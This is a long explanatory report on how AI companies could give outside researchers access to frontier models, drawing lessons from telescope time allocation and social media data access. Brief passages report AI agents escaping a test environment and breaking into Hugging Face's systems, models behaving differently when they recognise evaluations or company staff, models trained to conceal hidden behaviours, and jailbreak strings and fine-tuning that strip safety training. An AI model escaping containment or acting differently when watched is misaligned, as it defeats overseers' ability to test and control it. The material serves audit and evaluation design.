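# Designing External Researcher Access to Frontier AI Models: Lessons from Telescopes, Particle Physics and Social Media Data

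## What is being shared, and how a model differs from a telescope

External researcher access means letting people outside an AI company study its models. It matters most for frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time, which companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google usually keep on their own servers. Outsiders can send these models questions and read the answers through a chat window or a paid programming interface (an API). They normally cannot see the weights (the billions of numbers, set during training, that determine how a model responds), the training data or the company's internal test results. Many academics, non-profit evaluators and government institutes would like to see them.

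Anyone designing a programme to give outside researchers access has to deal with the holder, meaning the organisation that owns or runs the thing under study, and the holder has reasons to refuse. Access takes computing time and staff hours. *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024), from NTIA, an agency of the US Commerce Department, lists three risks: researchers may face legal claims for breaking terms of service, companies may lose trade secrets or weaken their controls against misuse, and people whose records are in the data may lose their privacy. The list omits embarrassment, but a company that opens its model to outsiders also risks press reports that a safeguard does not work.

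For now, frontier AI companies largely control what gets assessed, who runs the tests, who pays, what becomes public and how the results are interpreted (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, 2026). Astronomers, particle physicists and social media researchers have all had to work out how to share an expensive or privately owned instrument. How much of their experience applies to AI depends on what the company is sharing and for what purpose.

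### Three purposes of access

People use the word "access" for three activities that make different demands on the holder.

Research on the model examines how a model behaves and why, including whether it deceives its users and what its internal computations represent. Researchers choose their own questions and publish for their field. For this kind of work, OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program application* offers up to $1,000 in API credits, which are valid for 12 months and only for public models. Anthropic gives credits to safety and alignment researchers, also only for public models.

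Safety assessment checks a company's claim, such as that a model cannot give a novice serious help with a biological weapon. It often happens before release and against a deadline, and the result can inform the release decision. Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* names the UK AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the non-profit METR among the bodies that have tested its models. The main risk is a false negative, in which an evaluator who saw too little passes a dangerous model. Evaluators typically get limited access, information and time, according to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026).

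Using a model as a research tool is different from studying the model itself. A biologist who asks a model to analyse genetic data is studying genes and does not need to know how the model acquired its abilities. Companies are far more generous with this kind of access. OpenAI's *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* promises 100,000 researchers free use of its frontier models, as part of a commitment of more than $250 million to outside science through 2027. Anthropic gives scientists up to $20,000 in credits for six months.

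Each participant in the ChatGPT programme gets a year of service roughly equivalent to a $200-a-month subscription, according to Axios' *OpenAI offers 100,000 academics free ChatGPT access* (2026). At list price that is worth about $2,400, more than twice the largest grant OpenAI offers for a project about its models. Axios also pointed out that the programme does not meet a central request of people who study AI itself, which is access to the weights and the training data. A company can therefore announce that a very large number of researchers have access even though nobody outside the company has examined the model's internals.

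Specialists also confuse these two kinds of access. Commenters on *Model access for third-parties*, a 2026 forum post by an advocate of wider access, had to sort out whether METR's "access" to a new OpenAI model meant permission to study it or to work with it. One commenter said that studying a model requires, beyond ordinary use, fine-tuning (training the model further on chosen examples), a view of its internals, and the ability to write the opening of its reply. The post was mainly about using models as research tools. Its author expected public models to lag three to six months behind the best internal ones, which would leave outside safety researchers with weaker assistants than the companies' own staff have. A safety researcher may well need both kinds of access, and a programme that provides one does not automatically provide the other.

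### Structured access

Structured access is a middle option between publishing a model and locking it away. It lets people use or study a model under set conditions without giving them a copy. The term comes from Shevlane's *Structured Access* (2022). Until then, AI researchers had mostly argued about which information to publish and which to withhold. Shevlane started from the idea that a model is both a tool and information, in the form of a file that anyone who has it can inspect and copy. A developer can let people use the tool in certain ways while keeping the file.

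Withholding part of the information does not achieve the same goal, because no partial disclosure limits people to harmless uses. Shevlane's example is DialoGPT, a chatbot that Microsoft researchers worried would produce offensive text. They published the model without the last piece of code needed to generate replies. Users either couldn't use the model at all or found substitute code online and could use it without restriction.

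Structured access needs two sets of controls. Use controls limit who can use the model and for what, through the model's training or through procedures such as vetting applicants and monitoring queries. Modification and reproduction controls stop a user from retraining the model to remove those limits or building a copy without them. Both are much easier to enforce when the model stays on the developer's servers. The developer can also change the rules or withdraw a capability later, which is not possible with a published file because it cannot be recalled.

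Shevlane was writing about structured access as a way to deploy AI safely, with OpenAI's GPT-3 as the early example, but also saw a use for it in research. Outsiders could upload an analysis tool for the developer to run on the model, or approved researchers could get deeper access if they agreed not to pass on anything that would help someone rebuild the model. Bucknall and Trager (2023) examined this use in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*. They concluded from published studies and interviews with AI researchers that lack of access to the relevant models often limits research, and that the access a project needs varies greatly with its field.

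### Four instruments compared

Telescopes, particle detectors and social media platforms each resemble a frontier model in some respects. The table sets out typical cases.

| | Telescope | Particle detector | Platform's data | Frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is scarce | Observing hours | Running time, and people who understand the detector | Permission and staff time; copies of the data cost little | Computing time, staff time and permission |
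| What must stay secret | Little, after a first period for the team that proposed the observation | Unfinished analyses | Users' personal data; details of ranking systems | Weights, training methods, security details, users' conversations |
| What someone could misuse | Very little | Very little | Personal data, for surveillance or targeting | The model's abilities, for example in hacking or biology |
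| Whether a finding can harm the holder | Rarely | Rarely | Yes | Yes |
| Who decides on access | The observatory's director, advised by panels of astronomers | The collaboration of institutes that built the detector | The company; in the EU, the law can compel the largest platforms | Usually the company |
| Whether the instrument stays the same during a study | Largely | Largely, between planned upgrades | No, the company keeps adjusting it | Only while the company keeps that version running |

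Telescopes seem most useful as a model for handling scarcity. *STScI Announces the JWST Cycle 5 General Observer Program* (Cowing, 2026) reports that astronomers submitted 2,855 proposals for the James Webb Space Telescope's fifth annual round of observing, and the observatory selected 254, or about one in eleven. A telescope can point in only one direction at a time, but an AI company can run many copies of a model side by side. Money therefore relieves much of the shortage of computing time, though not the shortage of staff who can help outsiders.

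Secrecy and the risk of misuse make a frontier model more like a social media platform than a telescope, and in one way harder to share. Researchers cannot take a telescope away by using it, but people have used ordinary API access to infer a model's design, extract its training data and train imitations on its answers, according to a review of earlier work in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026).

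### Who gains from a discovery

The Space Telescope Science Institute (STScI) runs the science programmes of Hubble and Webb. It tracks the papers astronomers write from the telescopes' data, and its *Explore Missions Publications* describes the tally as one measure of the institute's influence. *Hubble Space Telescope Science Metrics* (Meylan, Madrid and Macchetto, 2004) similarly judged Hubble's effectiveness by counting papers and citations. So a paper that overturns a theory of galaxy formation counts in the observatory's favour, whichever theory it is.

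Astronomers use a telescope to study something else, whereas researchers who study or assess a frontier model are examining the holder's own product. Hubble itself came under similar scrutiny in 1990, when its first images showed that the main mirror had the wrong shape and NASA had to answer for it.

An AI company is in the same position as an observatory only when scientists use its model as a tool. OpenAI promotes users' work on fusion devices and a proof in theoretical computer science in the announcement of its academic programme, since each success reflects well on the model. This probably partly explains why AI companies are more generous to scientists who use models as tools than to those who study the models themselves. Security is another reason. OpenAI and Anthropic both told Axios that keeping weights closed helps prevent misuse.

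Both companies have said that outside evaluators should have editorial independence. But two people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) said the companies privately sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared for their trade secrets. Both companies were also seeking trillion-dollar valuations in possible stock market listings, Reuters noted, so an unfavourable finding could be very costly.

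Companies do gain something from scrutiny. *Expanding External Access* argues that deeper access helps evaluators catch dangers that shallow tests miss and raises outsiders' trust in the company. But trust is a diffuse benefit, while a bad finding harms a specific product at a specific time. Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024), in *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance*, doubted that companies would govern access well by default, especially where doing so conflicts with their duties to investors. Rules for AI companies therefore need to work even without the company's goodwill, which an observatory's rules can take for granted.

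### How long the instrument lasts

Hubble reached orbit in April 1990, and astronauts last changed its instruments in 2009. *Building a Roadmap for Hubble Science into the 2030s* (2026) invited astronomers to propose what the telescope should do next. Its allocation process is also slow. STScI's *Hubble Space Telescope Call for Proposals for Cycle 34* set a deadline of April 16, 2026, with results due by late July and observations between November 2026 and October 2027.

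That calendar is too slow for AI models. A team that had applied in April to study Claude Opus 4.1 would have heard back in late July, days before Anthropic retired the model on August 5, a year after the date in its version name. GPT-5, which dates from August 2025, would have been available only early in the observing year, because OpenAI has scheduled its shutdown for December 11, 2026. OpenAI gives at least six months' notice for its main models. Anthropic promises at least 60 days, and its *Model deprecations* acknowledges that researchers "lose access to models for ongoing and comparative studies".

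Developers can remove controls from a model that remains available. Anthropic has dropped the temperature setting from its newest API version. This setting controls how random a model's word choices are, and researchers have often turned it down to make results easier to repeat. OpenAI is closing self-service fine-tuning, and existing customers will be unable to start new jobs from January 6, 2027.

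Unlike a star, a model can also respond to who is observing it. In September 2026, Krywko reported in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that researchers at the non-profit Transluce had kept tasks the same and varied who the model believed it was talking to. The effects were small on average, but models gave more cautious answers to people they took for AI company employees. An evaluator with special access might therefore see slightly different behaviour from what the public sees.

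Findings about a model are less useful when the model is soon replaced. Kalkar and colleagues argue that conclusions about one version should not automatically be applied to the next. Yet the loss of access to old models is partly a choice. Anthropic retires models to free computing capacity but has committed to preserving their weights, so the models still exist after researchers can no longer use them. Astronomy shows how much research an open archive can support. *The Impact of the MAST Data Archive* (2025) found more than 37,000 refereed articles that used data from one NASA archive, many of them written years or decades after the mission that collected the data had ended.

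### Independence, confidentiality and gatekeeping

Three tests help to judge any access arrangement, and one recent case illustrates all three. In 2026, autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to Goyal and colleagues, the only outside investigation consisted of three researchers working for six days at OpenAI's offices.

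Independence is the outsider's freedom to choose the question and method and to publish conclusions the holder dislikes, without needing the holder's consent or risking their income or next invitation. The Hugging Face investigators had to keep to seven questions agreed beforehand. Pressure can also be less explicit. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns that the conditions of an outside assessment can favour quick numerical tests over slower study of social effects. Embedded evaluators, who work inside the company, may also come to see its staff as friends. Moving the work to government doesn't guarantee independence either. PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) described Commerce Department officials whom the administration had asked to report informally to a White House office.

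Confidentiality concerns which information must stay inside the company, whom the secrecy protects and how long it must last. A good arrangement protects that information and lets researchers publish everything else. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the investigators' report, and nearly everything they were there to find out was non-public. Narrower wording helps but doesn't fully solve the problem. A person familiar with past dealings told Reuters that what a company regards as crucial intellectual property can overlap with what an outsider needs to judge a model's risk.

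Gatekeeping is the power to decide which researchers and projects get access. The test is who holds that power, what criteria they apply and whether anyone can challenge a refusal. The gatekeeper is not always the holder. Under STScI's *HST Proposal Submission Policies*, panels of astronomers and a Telescope Allocation Committee recommend Hubble proposals to the institute's director, so the holder approves a choice that other scientists have largely made. OpenAI did not let the Hugging Face investigators query the main model involved in the breach. In September 2026 Anthropic declined to let the UK AI Security Institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, although the two had worked together before (Ticong, 2026, *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*). Shevlane had foreseen the objection that structured access concentrates this power in the developer's hands.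 He suggested that governments could set a minimum level of access for researchers, or that an independent body could host many companies' models and decide who may use them.

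## Matching the level of access to the research question

The designer of an access programme must first decide how much of the model to open. Bucknall and Trager recommended giving each project the minimum access it needs, because any more creates another way for secrets to leak and takes more of the company's staff time. To apply that rule, the designer must know what researchers can learn from each kind of access.

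### What each kind of access reveals

With prompting, also called black-box access, the researcher sends inputs to the model, often thousands of them by script, and records the answers. This can show, for instance, that a model writes working malware or rates one group's job applications lower. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) compares it to crash-testing a car without inspecting the parts. The same test works on any model that takes the same kind of input, so evaluators can reuse it across companies.

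Access to output probabilities lets researchers measure a model's behavior more precisely. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it computes a probability for every token it could write next. A researcher who can see that a model gives "yes" a 3% probability learns from one query what would otherwise take hundreds of repeated queries to estimate. The drawback for the company is that outsiders can use these probabilities to work out some details of the model's design.

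Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and companies often show users only a summary of it. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, by Charnock and colleagues, explains that the raw reasoning text is mainly useful because it helps an evaluator better tell whether a model failed a task because it lacked the ability or because it declined. The text is useful evidence but not a reliable record, since the reasons a model gives for an answer may not be what produced it.

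Testing a version without safeguards shows what a user could get by defeating them. Developers usually train the public model to refuse harmful requests and add separate filters that screen inputs and outputs. A "helpful-only" version lacks the refusal training. If evaluators can also switch the filters off, they can measure the model's abilities and the strength of each safeguard separately.

Fine-tuning on the researchers' own examples can bring out abilities that safety training has hidden but not removed. In several experiments, a small number of harmful examples undid a model's safety training almost entirely. Some projects also need a custom loss function, which lets the researcher define what the training penalises.

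Activations are the numbers a network computes at each layer as it processes an input. Researchers can train a probe, a simple classifier, to detect a concept in them, or they can change the activations and see whether the answer changes. Gradients show how a small change to an input or a weight would alter the output, so an algorithm can use them to search for inputs that make the model fail, instead of guessing. White-box access includes activations, gradients and weights. Researchers can also run such experiments through an interface to the company's servers, without the company releasing the weights.

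Training checkpoints are copies of the model saved at different stages of training, and they show when an ability or habit appeared. Model families are sets of models that differ in one respect, such as size, which helps researchers isolate a cause.

Access to training data lets researchers trace a model's behaviour to its source and look for illegal material. *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (Harrington and Vermeulen, 2024) cites audits that found racist content and child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, an open dataset used to train several image models. Such findings help explain why companies keep their own data closed, as do copyright lawsuits and competition. Researchers cannot tell from the data alone how a model behaves, because the same data can produce many different models.

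Internal documents and conversations with staff show what the company tested, what it found and why it went ahead. Staff can also save outsiders a lot of work, because fine-tuning a large model well may depend on settings that its developers took weeks or months to find.

People often sort these forms of access into black-box, grey-box (some internal information), white-box and "outside-the-box" (data, documents and other context), but they disagree about where the lines fall. Charnock and colleagues' scheme counts fine-tuning on one's own data as grey-box, *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) counts it as white-box, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) classifies custom fine-tuning as outside-the-box. An agreement that promises "grey-box access" is therefore too vague, and it would be safer to list each permitted method.

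### What researchers lacked in 2023

Bucknall and Trager wanted to know how safety researchers accessed models and which forms of access they wanted but lacked. They reviewed 66 papers, made up of safety papers that Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and two smaller organisations had published since 2020 and relevant papers that cited those. For each, they recorded which models the researchers had studied and how they had accessed them. They also interviewed 12 researchers.

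Company researchers studied their own organisation's models in 26 of 37 papers. Only one of the 18 academic papers did so, while ten used open models and five used an API. None of the 19 papers on alignment (making models behave as people intend) relied on an API, probably because about three-quarters of them involved fine-tuning. Evaluation papers used APIs the most, since they mainly observe behaviour.

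Seven interviewees, all with academic posts, said that access could determine whether a project went ahead. Eight complained about missing information. In one case, an author attributed a model's odd behaviour to a training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and learned after publication that the company had not used it on that model. Seven said it was hard to study abilities that appear only in the largest models. One described research on whether models can keep track of what "x" and "y" stand for. The best closed models did this easily but the open ones struggled, so there was little point in looking inside the open ones for the mechanism.

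The sample is small and leans towards the companies whose publications seeded it. It also omits papers that were never written because researchers lacked access, although the interviews partly make up for that.

The resulting proposal was a research API, a service for approved researchers with five features beyond ordinary prompting:

- information about each model's size, training data and fine-tuning
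- output probabilities and a choice of sampling methods
- stable versions that stay available after newer models come out
- fine-tuning, with an explanation of how the company's procedure works
- families of related models

Bucknall and Trager left out activations and weights because they were sensitive and the methods for studying them were immature. Since then, outsiders have lost some control over sampling and some access to fine-tuning, because Anthropic removed the temperature setting and OpenAI closed self-service fine-tuning.

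### Access, information and time

In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues proposed a scheme for evaluators who test models for dangerous capabilities. It separates three things often lumped together as "access": what evaluators can do with the model, what the company tells them about it, and how long they have. The information covers the model's training data and deployment, and the company's own test results and safeguards. The scheme combines these dimensions into three access levels, AL1 to AL3, each of which includes the one before.

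| | AL1 | AL2 adds | AL3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model access | Prompting before release; checkpoints; helpful-only versions; raw reasoning text; switching filters on and off | Fine-tuning on the evaluator's data; choice of sampling method; output probabilities; the filters' responses | All activations, gradients and raw output scores; fine-tuning with a custom loss function; direct access to the filters |
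| Training data | Excluded topics and sources; included topics with both harmless and harmful uses; areas covered by fine-tuning and safety training; the document describing intended behaviour | Nothing further | Detailed breakdown of the datasets; how the company selected and filtered them |
| Deployment | The standing instructions given to the model; its tools and permissions | Settings for connected tools and data; sampling settings | Design of the software that lets the model act as an agent |
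| Company's own tests | Statements about the results, including any that conflict | Detailed description of methods | Full reports and transcripts; analysis of how well safeguards work |
| Safeguards | List of measures; design and performance of filters | Nothing further | Filter thresholds; safety training data; rules on employees' access |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
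| Suggested use | Minor updates or low-risk models | Large gains in capability | Very large gains, or a release decision that depends on the result |

Even AL1 includes much more than an ordinary API account provides. Its label, "minimal information", is a little misleading, because the details about filters count as "substantial" on Charnock and colleagues' own scale. They match the levels to three standards of "appropriate" access in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and judge AL2 clearly feasible for companies. In practice, access has often fallen short of AL1, at least in the time allowed. Outside evaluators had about a week with each of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. No outside evaluator had yet tried white-box access on a closed model.

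The dimensions of access affect each other. An evaluator with one week cannot make much use of hundreds of pages of documents. Output probabilities can partly make up for a short deadline because they give precise results from fewer queries. But some gaps remain whatever else the company provides. For example, a backdoor (a hidden trigger that makes the model misbehave) is very hard to find by prompting, even with the full training data.

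The three dimensions seem more useful for research programmes than the three levels. Someone studying how a model represents a concept needs activations, which belong to AL3, but does not need the company's filter thresholds. Charnock and colleagues themselves suggest treating the scheme as a menu.

### Why prompting alone can mislead

Casper and colleagues argue that prompting cannot support a rigorous audit, mainly because it can reveal failures but cannot prove that there are none. There are far too many possible inputs to test, so the evaluator has to guess which ones matter, and the result depends on those guesses. A developer who knows the tests can also train the model to pass them without fixing the underlying flaw.

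Prompting also hides which part of the system produced an answer. If a chatbot refuses a dangerous request, an outsider can't tell whether the model refused or a filter blocked the request. White-box methods also find different failures. Researchers created some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by using gradients to design strings of apparent gibberish against an open model. They then found that the same strings worked on the closed models. A person typing prompts would be very unlikely to find them.

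Capable models may also recognise a test and behave well during it. *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (2026) concludes that a lack of observed failures is then no longer strong evidence of safety. It proposes training probes on the model's activations to see whether the probes can distinguish a test from real use. If they can, the model has the information it would need to behave differently, even if nobody has observed it doing so.

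Companies object to deeper access mainly on grounds of security and cost. Bucknall and Trager acknowledge that someone with comprehensive access to activations could approximately reconstruct a model's weights. Evaluators who work for several companies could also carry know-how from one to another. Casper and colleagues answer that auditors can run their tests on the developer's servers or premises under confidentiality agreements, and that employees who move to competitors may be a greater risk. That is a reasonable answer on security, but it adds to the cost because someone inside the company has to build the interface, supervise visitors and answer questions. Charnock and colleagues note that the people qualified to do this may have no time. A company can probably support deep access for a few projects but not for hundreds.

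There is also evidence that deeper access does not always help. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret loyalty to a country, and trained them all not to admit it. An AI agent then investigated each model and guessed its hidden behaviour up to ten times. With ordinary chat access, the agent identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0% with only black-box access. It used a second AI model to write many varied passages for the target to continue as plain text, outside the usual chat format. Tools that read or altered activations helped with some models but made little difference or worsened results with others.

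This weakens the assumption that white-box access is always better, but it does not make a chat window sufficient. The three most successful tools all let the agent control the format of the conversation, for instance by writing the start of the model's reply, which a chat window does not allow. The result also depends on the investigator. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the agent sometimes had useful evidence but failed to draw the right conclusion from it. A human expert or a stronger agent might get more from the same activations.

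The same figures show how easily a weak test gives false reassurance. Suppose half of all models had a hidden flaw of this kind and the agent never raised a false alarm. The chance that a model was flawed would still be about 39% after a clean result from a chat-only investigation, and about 30% after a clean result with the best tool. Someone who read only "no hidden behaviour found" would probably assume a much lower figure. Casper and colleagues therefore want every audit to state what access the auditors had, which costs the company almost nothing.

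### Three questions and the access they need

To test whether a model that screens job applicants treats men and women differently, a researcher needs at least to be able to prompt it. The researcher writes pairs of applications that differ only in signs of the applicant's sex, submits them many times and compares the scores. The model has to stay the same throughout, and the researcher needs to know its instructions and settings. Access to output probabilities would reduce the number of queries needed.

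New York City's law on automated hiring tools shows why researchers should be able to choose the inputs. It requires annual bias audits that compare selection rates by sex and race, normally using records of past applicants. The auditor is not allowed to infer missing demographic data, so even a large set of records can contain too few usable cases. In that case the rules allow test data, which an auditor can create and use only by querying the system.

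Prompting can support a finding that a model scored particular applications differently, but it gives much weaker support for the claim that the model is unbiased. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) compared ordinary input tests with a method that alters the model's activations, and the internal method often indicated substantial bias where the input tests had shown little. A researcher who wants to conclude that a model is unbiased therefore needs access to its activations as well.

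**Does the network represent a concept that its output does not mention?** Prompting is not enough to answer this, because the question is about the network's internals. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), a model refused to state the user's gender even though its activations carried strong signals for "female". Researchers need at least the ability to run chosen inputs and train probes on the resulting activations. They may not need to see the raw numbers, since the company's server could train the probe and return only its accuracy.

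Casper and colleagues apply this to sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. If no classifier could tell from a model's activations whether a user had claimed to be liberal or conservative, that would be stronger evidence against political sycophancy than any number of balanced answers. But a classifier may fail because it is too simple, and a successful one shows only that the activations contain the information, not that the model uses it. To test whether the model uses it, researchers also need to be able to change the activations and see how the answer changes.

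**Did training reward deception?** Prompting might reveal that a model deceives people, and probes might show that it represents the truth while saying something else, but neither would show why. One of Bucknall and Trager's interviewees pointed out that without the training data, a researcher who sees a worrying behaviour can't tell whether the model copied it from examples or developed it by generalising from something else.

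The researcher would need at least the instructions or scoring model that graded answers during training, a sample of graded answers, and checkpoints from before and after that stage. They would not need the final model's weights. They would look for cases where a false but pleasing answer scored higher than an honest one, then prompt the checkpoints to see whether deception increased. Talking to the staff who designed the scoring would help explain gaps in the records.

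Around 2017, Facebook's News Feed ranking gave "reactions" such as the angry face five times as much weight as "likes". According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, this amplified emotional content, the company did not detect the problem until 2019, and the public learned of it from a whistleblower in 2021. An outsider with the scoring formula could have questioned the choice much earlier. Training records similarly show what an AI company rewarded, but researchers still have to test the finished model to find out what it learned.

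### Keeping the version available

All three studies depend on the model staying available. Once a company withdraws a version, other researchers can reanalyse the saved answers but cannot repeat the experiment to check for mistakes or try a different wording. The loss is greater for activations, because teams rarely save more than a small part of them.

A fixed model name is not always enough because, as Harrington and Vermeulen point out, companies may change the surrounding filters without changing the model. Image generators from OpenAI and Google, for example, used a component that added words to users' prompts to make pictures of people more diverse. Anyone who tested such a system for bias without knowing this would have measured the model and the added words together, and could have got a different result after an unannounced change.

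When a model is evaluated before release, the company may still be changing it. Charnock and colleagues warn that over 20 business days the tested version can become too different from the one the public receives. Evaluators should therefore identify the exact version they tested in their report and be able to rerun at least their most important tests on the final one.

A programme could promise to keep the model version used in a study, with its filters and settings, until the study has gone through peer review and others have had time to repeat it. The version need not be publicly available. A company that already preserves the weights of retired models could reload one for approved researchers at set times, which would cost far less than running it continuously.

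### A shared facility for open-weight models

Some researchers can do without access from the companies by studying open-weight models, which anyone can download. The largest are still difficult to use, because just loading a model with 530 billion parameters takes about a terabyte of memory on specialised chips, spread over several machines. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) examined 184 papers on the internals of AI models. Of those published since February 2023, 60.6% studied models that scored below 40% on a standard multiple-choice knowledge test, even though much better open models had been released.

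The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) tries to close that gap. NSF, the US government's science funding agency, gave Northeastern University $9 million to build it. The facility runs on a supercomputer at the University of Illinois and is free for researchers and teachers with a US affiliation or collaborator, according to NDIF's *The Fabric*. NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* lists models including Meta's Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters, and users can request others, including training checkpoints. *eDIF* (2025) describes a European counterpart that uses the same architecture.

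Researchers use a free software library called NNsight to write an experiment on their own computer, specifying which activations to read or change and which results to save. NNsight turns the code into a compact description, and the server inserts those steps into the running model and sends back only the saved results. In one example from Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, a few lines of code set three neurons to a high value, and the model completed "The truth is the" with "lie" instead of "truth". Because the model is already loaded, many people can share it, and a job may take less than a second. On an ordinary supercomputer, each team would have to reserve machines and load its own copy.

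NDIF shows that researchers can study a model's internals in detail through a remote service without receiving the weights. However, its task is easier than an AI company's would be, because the weights of its models are already public and it does not matter if a user reconstructs them from the results. A company could install the open-source NNsight software on its own servers, but it would have to decide which results were safe to return.

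NDIF also cannot replace access to closed models. Bau (2024), in *Creating a Resilient AI Ecosystem with NDIF and NNsight*, complained that independent researchers cannot examine the internals of such models, and a facility for open models does not change that. It does not hold the companies' filters, training records or internal test results either. A team can use it to develop a probe for deception on Llama, but only Anthropic or OpenAI can check whether the probe works on Claude or GPT, or allow someone else to check.

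## Running a call for proposals, as telescopes do

A company that can support deep access for only a few projects has to choose among applicants. Observatories do this every year. The Space Telescope Science Institute (STScI) publishes its rules, instructions to reviewers and results, so a designer can go through the procedure and see which parts would suit an AI company.

Astronomers submitted 1,173 proposals for Webb's first annual cycle, according to Universe Today's *Demand for JWST's Observational Time Hits A New Peak*. For Cycle 6, which closed on October 1, 2026, they submitted 3,639 proposals requesting 138,460 hours, according to STScI's *Cheops Guest Observers Opportunity*. STScI had offered 7,700 hours, so oversubscription, the time requested divided by the time available, was 18 to 1, up from about 12 to 1 a year earlier. Time on Hubble is easier to get. For Hubble's latest cycle,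 STScI offered up to 2,700 orbits of the Earth, each lasting about an hour and a half, and received 780 observing proposals requesting 20,487, a ratio of about 7.5 to 1.

### From the call to the observation

STScI (2026) opened the Cycle 6 call on July 20 to universities, companies and government agencies in any country. A team seeking 60 hours to study the atmospheres of several distant planets would submit a form specifying every observation, together with a short document that made the scientific case and described the observations without identifying the applicants.

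STScI's *JWST How Your Proposal is Evaluated* warns applicants that few or none of their reviewers may know their subfield, so the scientific case has to persuade astronomers in general. The technical part must show that the project needs Webb rather than a cheaper telescope, and it must justify the number of planets and hours requested. Reviewers must accept or reject the request without trimming it, which discourages teams from asking for 60 hours in the hope of getting 40.

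Incorrect formatting can disqualify a proposal. STScI's *JWST Cycle 5* (2026) lists 75 proposals disqualified in the previous cycle, about 2.6% of the total. Of these, 26 had altered the template, fonts or margins, and 22 had broken the anonymity rules.

STScI's staff choose the reviewers and decide who reads what, partly with software that analyses the proposals' text. Reviewers can't see the applicants' names, so they give the staff a list of people whose work they should not judge. Under STScI's *Conflicts of Interest*, the list covers family, recent students and supervisors, close collaborators and strong competitors. It also covers anyone involved in a closely competing proposal, meaning one so similar that an impartial panel would be unlikely to approve both. A reviewer with a conflict may not read or grade the proposal and leaves the meeting while others discuss it.

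Five reviewers grade the 60-hour proposal from 1 (best) to 5 on three equally weighted criteria: its importance within its subfield, its importance outside it, and its suitability for Webb. Reviewers typically spend 30 to 45 minutes on each proposal, according to *JWST Cycle 5 Discussion Panelist Orientation* (Peeples, Valenti and Levy, 2025). Only the best-graded 30 to 35% of proposals go forward to a meeting. Each panellist may ask to add one of the others, but an added proposal very rarely wins telescope time.

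At the four-day online meeting, one reviewer introduces each proposal and everyone without a conflict of interest grades it again. The chair does not vote. Panellists assume that the observations are feasible, and ask STScI's instrument specialists if something is unclear. The panel then adjusts the ranking to avoid near-duplicates and keep a balance of topics.

Each panel has a pool of hours and recommends proposals from the top of its list until the pool runs out. The pool is larger for fields whose applicants request more hours. This rule may be fair among branches of astronomy, but an AI company that copied it would give most of its places to whichever research topic was fashionable.

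Reviewers wait until the proposals are ranked to check whether the leading teams have the expertise to do the work. STScI's director then makes the final decision based on the committee's list. *JWST Cycle 5 Proposal Selection* (Moro-Martín and Hamanowicz, 2026) reports that the director received the recommendations on March 5, 2026, and STScI announced the results eight days later. STScI's staff still review the technical details of each winning proposal and look for overlap with earlier observations. The team may then wait months for its planets to come into view. About 20% of the telescope's time in the Cycle 5 year will go to observations left over from previous cycles.

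Unsuccessful teams learn which fifth of the ranking their proposal fell into and receive comments. For a 60-hour proposal, one reviewer combines the panel's remarks into a single report. Applicants for the smallest projects get each reviewer's comments word for word, because those reviewers never meet.

### Routes outside the main queue

An annual call cannot handle unexpected events between deadlines, such as a supernova. STScI may therefore reserve up to 10% of Webb's time for the director to award at any point in the year (*James Webb Space Telescope Director's Discretionary Time*). STScI's *JWST Cycle 5 Director's Discretionary (DD) Time Proposals* sets out the procedure. Applicants must show that they could not have applied in the last cycle and cannot wait for the next. Staff reject requests that are not urgent, then normally seek four outside reviews of those that remain. Review takes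 at least five days and typically about three weeks.

The director can also use this time strategically, and STScI has described a decision to devote about 500 hours of it to planets outside the solar system.

Astronomers can also get approval to observe an event that has not happened yet. A target-of-opportunity proposal specifies what event would trigger the observations and what the team would then do. In Cycle 5, the ordinary panels approved seven of these proposals out of 94. One of the seven is for observing an asteroid if one threatens the Earth.

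Guaranteed time rewards the people who built the instruments. Webb's planners set aside 4,020 hours for them over the first 30 months. Scientists who spend a decade building a camera publish less in the meantime, and many would probably not do it without some assurance that they could use the camera.

Large programmes (above 130 hours) have their own pool of time and committees. Otherwise, a panel that could spend 150 hours on one survey or on fifteen small projects could please more applicants by choosing the small projects, even if the survey were more valuable. For Cycle 6, STScI expected to set aside about 1,400 hours for large programmes and for "Treasury" programmes, which must produce data that other astronomers can use (*JWST New Features and Updates*).

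Researchers use archival proposals to request money for analysing existing data. These proposals need no telescope time, but STScI holds them to the same ranking cut-off as observing proposals because they use grants and other resources. In Cycle 5, STScI approved 24 of about 230 archival proposals.

The European and Canadian space agencies helped build Webb and are entitled to a minimum share of its time. STScI does not run a separate queue for them because, according to its *JWST Key Policies*, the normal selection already meets the requirement. Teams led from countries in the European agency won 26.5% of the hours in Cycle 5, and Canadian-led teams won 5.6%.

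### An invented laboratory with 20 places

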